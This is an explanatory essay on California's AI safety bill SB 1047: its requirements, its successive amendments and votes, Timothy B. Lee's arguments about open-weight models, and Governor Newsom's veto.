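# Timothy B. Lee's analysis of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and its veto

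## What SB 1047 would have required, and who supported and opposed it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those that did not. It would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

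The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote two articles about the bill in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee has a master's degree in computer science from Princeton and earlier reported for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica. He takes no money from investors or donors and aims to live off reader subscriptions. In July 2024, he argued that the bill could stop companies from releasing large open-weight models. In his article on the veto, he argued for regulating AI systems instead of models. The first argument depends closely on the bill's wording, which legislators changed substantially in the weeks after the July article.

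### Weights, fine-tuning and FLOPs

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a very big file of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers train the model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer has no way to withdraw it. Meta's Llama was the best-known American example in 2024.

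The usual way to modify such a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little more on new data. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write legal briefs, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. A modified version of an existing model is called a derivative model, and the person who makes it often has no connection to the original developer. One of the most contested questions about SB 1047 was how much responsibility the original developer should bear for derivative models made by others.

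The bill used the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a model's training to decide whether the model was big enough to regulate. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, and the total number used in training is a rough measure of a model's size. The threshold was 10^26 FLOPs, or a hundred trillion trillion. The bill also defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines capable of at least 10^20 FLOPs per second. A cluster at that minimum would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the threshold.

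The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024) that no model had reached the compute threshold as of June 2024, and that the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of it. The committee acknowledged that FLOPs are a proxy for danger and might be a bad one, because models above the threshold could prove harmless and a smaller model might one day be capable of serious harm.

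### What developers would have had to do

The duties are easiest to follow in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that went to the governor. They all refer to "critical harm", a term with four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
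- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill would not have held developers responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to put protections in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by well-funded and highly skilled attackers. The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled.

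The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test the model for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. It would also have had to explain how the tests accounted for what other people might later do to the model, including fine-tuning it and removing its safeguards. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request.

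Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The strictest provision would have prohibited the developer from releasing the model if it or its derivatives still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

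The obligations would have continued after release for as long as the model was in use. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from January 1, 2026. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of the model's weights or the model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

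The whistleblower section was broader than the rest of the bill. It would have barred developers from stopping employees from going to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punishing them for it. "Employees" included contractors and unpaid safety advisers. The section also protected warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover, and about dangers that broke no law.

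The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The main penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A court would have judged "reasonable care" partly by comparing the developer's protocol with those of companies making similarly powerful models, so a firm well below the industry norm would have risked being found liable.

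Two other parts of the bill drew less argument. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also outlined plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which would have depended on funding from the legislature.

### Three versions of the bill

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, and much of the confusion about it comes from people arguing over different versions. This section compares the version the Senate passed in May, the version current when Lee wrote in July, and the final text. The June 5 version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), shows the Senate's wording as struck-out text. For the July version, the middle column below follows the text that the privacy committee proposed on June 18, which the Assembly amended again on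 July 3. The July version remained current until August 19.

| | Senate, May 2024 | Assembly, June 2024 | Sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOPs, or performance to match a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 FLOPs and over $100 million in computing cost | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned version becomes a new covered model | Never, however much fine-tuning | At 3×10^25 FLOPs | At 3×10^25 FLOPs and over $10 million |
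| Standard for the developer | Tests must "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Compliance filing | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Main civil penalty | For a violation | For a violation, with no harm needed | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
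| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
| Outside audits | Optional | Mandatory from 2028 | Mandatory from 2026 |

In July, the bill looked the same as it had in June on the points that matter most for Lee's first article. On July 19, the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted the same double threshold of 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million. Another law firm, Foley & Lardner (2024), described a July bill that still required "reasonable assurance" and included the Frontier Model Division.

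The dollar threshold was a bigger change than it looks, because computing gets cheaper every year and a pure FLOP count would have covered smaller and smaller companies over time. The Senate's alternative test, matching the performance of a big 2024 model, would have covered them even sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. With the $100 million floor, a model had to be expensive as well as large. State officials could have revised the FLOP figure starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the floor.

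The "reasonable assurance" standard required a developer to be able to vouch that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The June 5 text helped by adding that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", but it left open how much certainty was required. "Reasonable care", the familiar test from negligence law, concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, and is met if the developer behaved as a careful company would. Some critics found even that too burdensome. Supporters answered that AI developers already owed reasonable care under existing law. That is a fair reply about the standard, but existing law did not spell out protocols, audits and filings.

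The August amendments also removed most of the penalties for companies whose lapses had hurt nobody. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's own side, listed this change first. The final text still let the attorney general seek a court order against a company that was breaking the rules before any harm occurred. It also set separate fines for whistleblower violations and for failures by auditors and cluster operators.

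The bill's oversight provisions changed more than once. The Senate's version created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology to receive companies' certifications and issue guidance. The final version dropped the division and sent the filings to the attorney general. The existing Government Operations Agency would write the rules on thresholds and audits, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including one member of the open-source community, would approve them. The August amendments otherwise loosened the bill, but they moved the start of audits two years earlier than the June text had proposed.

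The rule on fine-tuned models had the most complicated history. In the Senate's version, a modified copy always counted as a derivative of the original model, even if someone else had spent heavily on retraining it. The June 5 version set a threshold at 25 percent of the original training computation, which the privacy committee replaced with 3×10^25 FLOPs. Anyone whose fine-tuning exceeded the threshold became the developer and took over the duties; otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible.

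The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the original developer could meet this responsibility. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. The bill made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computation. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It recommended the bill anyway and left the threshold for regulators to revise.

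The $10 million threshold that legislators added in August made it clearer who counted as a new developer, but it left a gap. Under the final wording, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning both used no more than 3×10^25 FLOPs and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a derivative nor a new model. The drafters probably meant cheap fine-tuning to leave the first developer responsible. The separate duty to test for later modifications covered cheap fine-tuning, so the mistake might not have mattered much in court.

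### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21 by 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces these figures from the official history. The press release from Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, lists the last vote as 29 to 9, probably because a senator added a vote after it went out. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though the summer's amendments mostly weakened the bill, most likely because the industry had noticed the bill by then.

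### Who lined up on each side

The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organization, sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it and worked with its author. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winners and two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to the law, said it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill.

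Supporters mainly argued that voluntary promises are not enough when the danger is mass death and the companies making the promises are racing each other. The privacy committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Supporters also stressed that the bill required little. Wiener called it "light touch", and the committee noted that developers already claimed to be running tests much like the ones in the bill, so on this view it mostly turned existing promises into obligations.

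The bill's opponents had more money and, by August, more members of Congress on their side. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, prominent AI researchers with ties to Stanford, spoke against it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

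Most of these opponents objected to making developers liable for other people's acts. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the user who intended the harm should be responsible, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of a model. Li and others added that companies afraid of such liability would stop publishing their models' weights, which would hurt universities and small firms. OpenAI argued instead that the federal government, not the fifty states separately, should set rules on risks of this size.

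In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The privacy committee cited their signatures as a reason for the bill. A year later, two of the three companies were asking California to drop the bill. This made them easy for supporters to criticize, though they were not necessarily being hypocritical, since one can believe in a risk and still think a particular law is a bad response to it.

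In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main request was that the state punish companies for causing catastrophes rather than for breaking rules beforehand. The August amendments met part of that request. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. The letter stopped short of endorsing the bill, though many people took it as an endorsement.

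### Two claims that were wrong

Some of what opponents said about the bill was false, or became false as the text changed. Opponents often claimed that every open-weight model would need a built-in kill switch, so that its developer could turn off copies on other people's machines. The privacy committee rejected this in June, saying that the shutdown duty applied to models that developers themselves controlled and that nobody would be downloading an "immutable kill switch". The final text made this explicit by limiting a full shutdown to models "controlled by a developer". The fear had some basis in the Senate's version, which had defined a shutdown as stopping the model on all computers in the possession of "a person", without limiting that to the developer.

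The other claim was that the bill would impose crushing compliance costs on startups. Under the final text, a startup would have had no developer duties unless it had spent $100 million on computing for one model or $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model. Again, the May version gave more reason for concern, because it set no minimum training cost for a covered model. By August, the startups' remaining concern was indirect. Many of them build products on open-weight models that much larger companies give away, and they could have been hurt if the law made those companies more reluctant to release them.

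## Lee's July 2024 argument that the bill could stop large open-weight releases

### The Y Combinator event

On July 25, 2024, Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 before a skeptical audience at the San Francisco headquarters of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Earlier that month he had sent an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The letter listed statements he considered false, including the claim that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. Lee attended the event and opened his article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* with it.

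Wiener told the audience that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. Andrew Ng, who spoke next, said he would struggle to work out what the bill required of him. *Will California’s Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a San Francisco Chronicle report that appeared on GovTech, includes a comparison that Lee left out. Ng likened the bill to a law requiring makers of electric motors to ensure that nobody used a motor illegally, and said, "I would stop making electric motors."

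Startup founder Jeremy Nixon asked Wiener whether the bill might hold back new models, as he said European rules had done. Wiener thought this unlikely because his bill was much narrower than the European law. Still, Meta had recently said it would keep future models out of the European Union because of the rules there.

Lee quoted another speaker, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices competition. She said open-weight models let "more small players" bring ideas to market. Her view supports open weights but is not evidence against the bill. Khan declined to comment on SB 1047 when the Chronicle asked, and Wiener later told the law and national security publication Lawfare that Khan had not opposed regulating AI.

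### From derivative models to a decision not to release

Lee acknowledged that Wiener had narrowed the bill in important ways and that some critics were still attacking provisions he had removed. But Lee thought the critics were right that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models, and he used Meta to show why.

Two days before the event, Meta had released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Lee judged it a little weaker than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that sharing its data center designs had saved the company billions of dollars, and that open models would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Lee was more interested in the people who use the weights: startups that cannot afford to train a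 large model, academic researchers, and anyone who wants to run a model on their own machine.

Meta used 3.8×10^25 FLOPs to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, or 38 percent of the bill's threshold of 10^26. Lee estimated that 10^26 FLOPs would cost roughly $100 million, which implies about $38 million for Llama 3.1. SB 1047 would not have covered that model, but a successor trained with 2.7 times as much computing power would have exceeded both the bill's computing threshold and its $100 million cost threshold. Lee thought Meta's next generation could easily be that large.

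Meta would then have needed a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but fine-tuning easily removes that training. Ng wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his readers, that open models had "no known defense" against this. Meta also cannot supervise the people who download its weights. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, made the same complaint in an open letter covered in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Because the protocol would have had to cover copies Meta could not control, Lee thought the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

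Lee's argument does not depend on a court reading the bill that way, because he expected big companies' lawyers to be cautious. He reasoned that if a law has several possible meanings and some could cost millions of dollars, a good lawyer tells the client to play it safe. Representative Zoe Lofgren made a stronger prediction, which Reason quoted. She wrote that developers' "natural response" would be to stop releasing open-source models, whereas Lee wrote only that the bill could have this effect.

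The bill's text supported Lee's first step better than his article shows. The June text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set it out, already prohibited releasing a model whose derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and it listed removing safeguards among the modifications that produce a derivative. Lee did not mention this prohibition, which is harder to argue around than the protocol. A lawyer for Meta might have argued that the protocol covered only models the developer would "produce", and that Meta does not produce a copy that a stranger modifies.

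The bill's fines are a less convincing deterrent. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the training cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model. That is a small sum for Meta, and small compared with the $500 million of damage that the bill used as a benchmark for critical harm. A company would have had more to fear from having to pay damages after a disaster, but Wiener pointed out in his letter that anyone harmed by a model could already sue for those under existing law.

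Wiener's letter was less accurate about the bill's own penalties. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had followed the developer's failure to test or take precautions. According to the committee's June summary, that kind of limit applied to damages and shutdown orders but not to the fine. Wiener defended the bill's treatment of open source mainly by pointing to the limits on the shutdown duty, which did not answer the objection about derivatives.

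### Could a developer test its way out?

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a better answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, which defended an earlier version of the bill. He read the bill as asking a developer to test its model, show that it could not help anyone build a nuclear weapon or bring down the power grid, and then publish it. He argued that other people could change the model's character afterwards, but not its "fundamental intelligence".

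This exposes a gap in Lee's argument. Removing a model's refusals is dangerous only if the model can provide dangerous help without them. Meta could remove the safeguards from its own model before release and test the result. If that version were of no real use to someone planning a biological attack, Meta could give some assurance about copies it would never see. Lee did not discuss this option, which would probably have been enough for many models just above the threshold.

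It would not have covered everything. Under the July text, the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning that used up to 3×10^25 FLOPs, or about $30 million of extra training at Lee's price. Somebody with that budget could do much more than remove refusals. For instance, they could train the model on specialist biology that Meta had deliberately left out. Alexander acknowledged the problem and wanted the law clarified, although he thought anyone with tens of millions of dollars to spend would probably build their own model instead.

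Alexander also accepted that once models really could do these things, testing would no longer clear them for open release, because anyone could undo their safety training. Companies would then have to stop publishing weights unless somebody invented safeguards that users couldn't remove. Alexander thought this sounded good, though he was unsure what would happen afterwards. He offered to bet that Meta would not stop in the near term. So he and Lee agreed that the bill could eventually end large open-weight releases, but disagreed about how soon and whether that would be a loss.

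### Three paths for training costs

The bill could have affected open-weight releases only if companies kept spending more than $100 million on a model and still wanted to give it away. Lee considered three ways training costs might change.

In the first scenario, training costs stay below $100 million. Computing gets cheaper every year, and when Lee wrote, the leading companies had been releasing mid-sized models that beat the previous generation's largest ones. If the price of computing halved, a developer could train a model with 2×10^26 FLOPs, twice the bill's original size threshold, and still have no obligations under the bill. Lee thought this could make the bill "toothless". Supporters of open weights would welcome that, but anyone who feared powerful models should not, because the danger depends on what a model can do rather than how much its developer spent.

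In the second, training becomes so expensive that no company releases its best models openly. Many people worried about AI accepted a projection by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that by about 2030 companies would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers for training. Lee doubted that even Zuckerberg could afford to publish models that expensive. A reader commenting on Lee's later Understanding AI article about the veto also expected companies to keep the first models with roughly human-level general ability closed, because they would be too valuable to give away. In that case, the bill would apply to the leading companies but would have no open releases to prevent.

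Lee saw "a good chance" of an outcome in between, with costs above $100 million but still low enough for Meta to keep its open-weight strategy. The bill could then split the market between stronger proprietary models and much weaker open ones. Startups that build on free weights would be stuck with the weaker models or have to buy access to the proprietary ones.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which the research lab Answer.AI published a month earlier, argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, but would block all large open-source development if legislators or courts stretched it to cover them. That argument rested on the bill's failure to define "deploy" and "release". Lee's argument is more plausible because it allows for outcomes between these two. But for his two-tier market to emerge, models costing more than $100 million would also have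 to be dangerous enough to fail the tests, or Meta's lawyers would have to be too nervous to rely on a passing result. Lee relied on the lawyers' nervousness and did not estimate how dangerous the models would be.

### Trucks, bombs and ordinary risks

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI, told Lee that if the bill stops companies from publishing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." In August, he argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that Meta would not be liable if an attacker could have done the same damage without Llama. But if the attacker needed Llama, and Meta could not take reasonable care to prevent the attack, he thought Meta would be negligent to publish the weights and should find another plan.

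Lee agreed with this reasoning for risks to human survival, the main concern of the bill's most important sponsor, but he doubted that large models posed such risks. He compared more ordinary dangers to those of trucks, which people use for many good purposes, though a few might fill one with fertilizer and diesel fuel to make a bomb. If the state required manufacturers to certify that nobody would use their trucks to cause critical harm, they might find it impossible to comply, yet Lee thought it would be crazy to ban trucks. He expected language models to be similar. Someone might well use one in a cyberattack that did more than $500 million of damage, but the same models would help companies find and fix their security weaknesses, and the defensive uses might far outweigh the attacks.

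The truck analogy is a good argument against holding manufacturers liable for every misuse of their products. It fits SB 1047 less well, because the bill covered only unreasonable risks of very large-scale harm. A truck also adds little to a bomber's abilities, because the bomber could use a van instead. The bill would have most affected models that gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, and governments do restrict products like that. Explosives are useful in mining and demolition, for example, but a mining company usually needs a license to buy them. Meta also cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty truck.

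The July version of the bill, though, was unusually vulnerable to Lee's comparison. The Senate's version had counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model, a test a truck maker would pass easily. The privacy committee removed this wording in June because it worried about cases such as a robot going on a stabbing spree, where the robot's maker could point out that anyone can pick up a knife. The replacement exempted only harm from information that was already public.

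Lee also divided the risks too neatly into threats to human survival and "garden-variety" ones. Most of what the bill called critical harm falls between the two. A biological weapons attack that killed ten thousand people would not threaten human survival, but few people would treat it as an ordinary downside of a useful technology. The cyberattack in Lee's example is at the mild end of the range. Mowshowitz noted that a recent failure at the security company CrowdStrike, which was not an attack, seemed to have caused more than $500 million of damage. He mentioned it to show that the risks the bill addressed were real, but it also suggests that an accident or attack could reach the bill's dollar threshold without being the kind of catastrophe that supporters usually described.

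### What the August amendments met, and what they left

Lee had asked whether Meta could defend itself in court by pointing to its model's benefits, and found the answer hard to predict. The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made that defense much stronger. Mowshowitz wrote that reasonable care "absolutely does balance costs versus benefits". American courts often follow a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947: a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that publishing a model adds a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion attack, an expected loss of $50 million. The burden of withholding the weights includes whatever users and defenders would lose. If that burden is $200 million, releasing the model is not negligent under the formula.

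Meta's lawyers would still have had reasons to hesitate. Attacks that a model helped to prevent are harder to document than the damage from an attack that happened. The California Legislature's final text listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, which covered the developer's protocol and its handling of risk but not the model's benefits, though a court could have considered other things too. One of the four was a comparison with developers of similarly powerful models. Most of those developers kept their weights private and could cut off a customer who misused a model, which Meta could not have done after an open release.

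The amendments also dealt with much of the truck problem. Harm now counted only if a model caused or "materially enabled" it. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. For cyberattacks, the final text required the model to carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it, so general help with programming would not have counted. The main fine now applied only after harm or an imminent threat, as Wiener's July letter had implied.

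The bill still made developers responsible for derivatives of their models, both in its testing requirement and in its prohibition on release. Negligence law would not have helped Meta much, because negligence depends on what a careful company would foresee, and people in the industry knew that users would strip out the safeguards.

The new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning did little for Meta either. A fine-tuner would have become responsible only after passing both the computing and dollar thresholds. At Lee's price, 3×10^25 FLOPs already cost about $30 million, so the dollar threshold would have changed nothing at first. Mowshowitz expected that much computing to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. If legislators meant the original developer to remain responsible for fine-tuning below $10 million, the amendment would then have protected fine-tuners by making Meta responsible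 for more of their work than under the July rule.

Two other provisions of the final text would have placed heavy burdens on open releases. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to make the actions of derivatives traceable to the model. That is difficult when a stranger runs a modified copy on a private machine, though Mowshowitz stressed that the duty did not require perfect attribution. The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to its products. Meta could have used its Llama license to prohibit users from building weapons, but not to make them take over its liability to the state if they did.

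## The veto, and Lee's case for regulating systems instead of models

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom had a month to decide on SB 1047 and used nearly all of it. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), a short letter to the state senate, he objected to regulating models by size. He thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The Assembly's privacy committee had made a similar point in June.

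Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill did not restrict functions at all. It would have required developers to take precautions before releasing a model, but would have placed no duties on a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails.

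Newsom also objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI can do and how fast that is changing. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Andrew Ng, who had campaigned against the bill, praised this reasoning in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

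Much of Newsom's veto letter could have served as an argument for a bill like SB 1047. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and he thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom did not mention open source in his veto letter, although twelve days earlier, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he had worried about the "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community, that legislation could have." According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he also said of California's place in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

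On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails". *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) names them as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their later report helped shape the state's next AI safety law. Newsom also signed a bill that day requiring the state's emergency office to study how AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through attacks that cause mass casualties.

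### Lobbying and ambition

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had just been worried about a chilling effect, yet was now rejecting the bill partly because it exempted smaller models. Hardly anyone had opposed SB 1047 for being too narrow, and a broader bill would have met more resistance. Wiener told KQED (*California Blinks*, 2024) that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was moving through the legislature. Newsom could have asked during those months for the bill to cover smaller models.

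The rival explanation is that Newsom gave in to the technology industry. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed a pressure campaign by companies that did not want liability for their models. There is good evidence that these companies had access to him. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Meta and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of the year. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, including the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied hard against SB 1047. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, added that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist.

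None of this shows that lobbying caused the veto. The $800,000 also paid for lobbying on dozens of other policies, and the recall donations came three years before the veto. The bill's supporters lobbied too, with help from Hollywood. Newsom also went against the same companies that year by signing a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, despite objections from a trade group whose members include Meta and Google.

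The evidence that political ambition motivated the veto is weaker. Some observers wondered whether Newsom wanted to avoid making enemies in Silicon Valley before a future run for president. But Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording Dean Ball, a libertarian-minded critic of the bill, had helped write. The poll does not rule out ambition, because a veto would still have done Newsom little political harm if few voters cared about the issue.

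Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered KQED a simpler explanation. Officials who could not judge the bill's technical effects heard many people in the industry call it dangerous, and a veto looked safer. On this account, lobbying mattered mainly because it made Newsom unsure. The explanation fits Newsom's remark, reported by the Los Angeles Times, that the outcome on a bill like this one could depend on how persuasive his last caller had been. It also fits his veto letter, which shares some language with a letter members of Congress sent in August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them calling the methods for reducing AI risks "still in their infancy" and complaining that the bill neglected "demonstrable" harms, and Newsom used both phrases.

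Mowshowitz argued that stock prices showed the industry's fears to be exaggerated. After Newsom's "chilling effect" remark, the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the prediction market Polymarket, yet AI companies' shares barely moved. But if the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 2 percent, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by only about half a percent, which is easy to miss in a normal day's trading. The prices are therefore evidence against a disaster for the industry, but not against a modest cost or harm to people who use open-weight models for free.

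### Lee's verdict

Lee published *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) in Understanding AI the day after the veto. He directed most of his criticism at Wiener's design of the bill. He did not discuss lobbying, and he never quite said that Newsom had made the right decision.

Lee wrote that some of the bill's supporters feared AI would become smarter than humans and kill or disempower them. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent. But Wiener usually talked about more ordinary dangers, such as hackers using AI. Lee thought this approach might have worked if the bill had covered only proprietary models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already taking many of the required precautions and could easily have afforded the rest.

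Open-weight models posed a "conundrum" for Wiener because anyone can remove their safeguards. Lee argued that a legislator who wants every large model to follow a set of safety rules therefore "basically can't allow" large open-weight ones. He thought SB 1047 "came pretty close" to banning them, because it made developers responsible for other people's modified copies.

That claim was stronger than the one he made in July, when he said the bill *could* limit such releases. Yet the August amendments, which he did not discuss, had since made Meta's position easier.

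Exempting open-weight models would have removed much of the opposition but been hard to defend as a safety policy, because the rules would have applied only to companies that kept control of their models. Mowshowitz called that idea "Looney Tunes". Lee argued that lawmakers should instead stop treating the model as the thing to regulate.

### Computer chips in 1984

Lee asked readers to imagine policymakers in 1984 worrying about how people might misuse computer chips. They predict that terrorists will use chips to set off bombs remotely and that voyeurs will hide tiny digital cameras in locker rooms. So a legislator proposes that Intel and Motorola test every new chip and certify that they have taken reasonable care to avoid producing one that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The quoted words come from SB 1047.

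The manufacturers could not sensibly do this, because they do not know what their customers will build. The same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera. In Lee's words, "safety is not a property of computer chips." He thought the same of AI models, which someone has to combine with other components to make a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a self-driving car. A regulator examining the finished system can ask whether it acts in the physical world, who its customers are and whether a person checks its decisions. Lee wanted lawmakers to debate specific questions, such as whether to allow apps that make fake nude images of real people, or whether AI hiring tools discriminate by race.

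Rules on AI systems could easily be stricter than SB 1047. Lee was not arguing for lighter regulation, but he shared some of Ball's worry that the rules would be stricter. Ball pointed to a California rule that already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz expected more and more such requirements, many of which would apply to the small businesses and academics that SB 1047 had exempted.

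The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a fuller version of Lee's argument six months earlier, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples was a phishing email, which is often an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a malicious website. The model that writes the message isn't shown the website, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They made the same argument about biology, where most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ones any biologist might ask.

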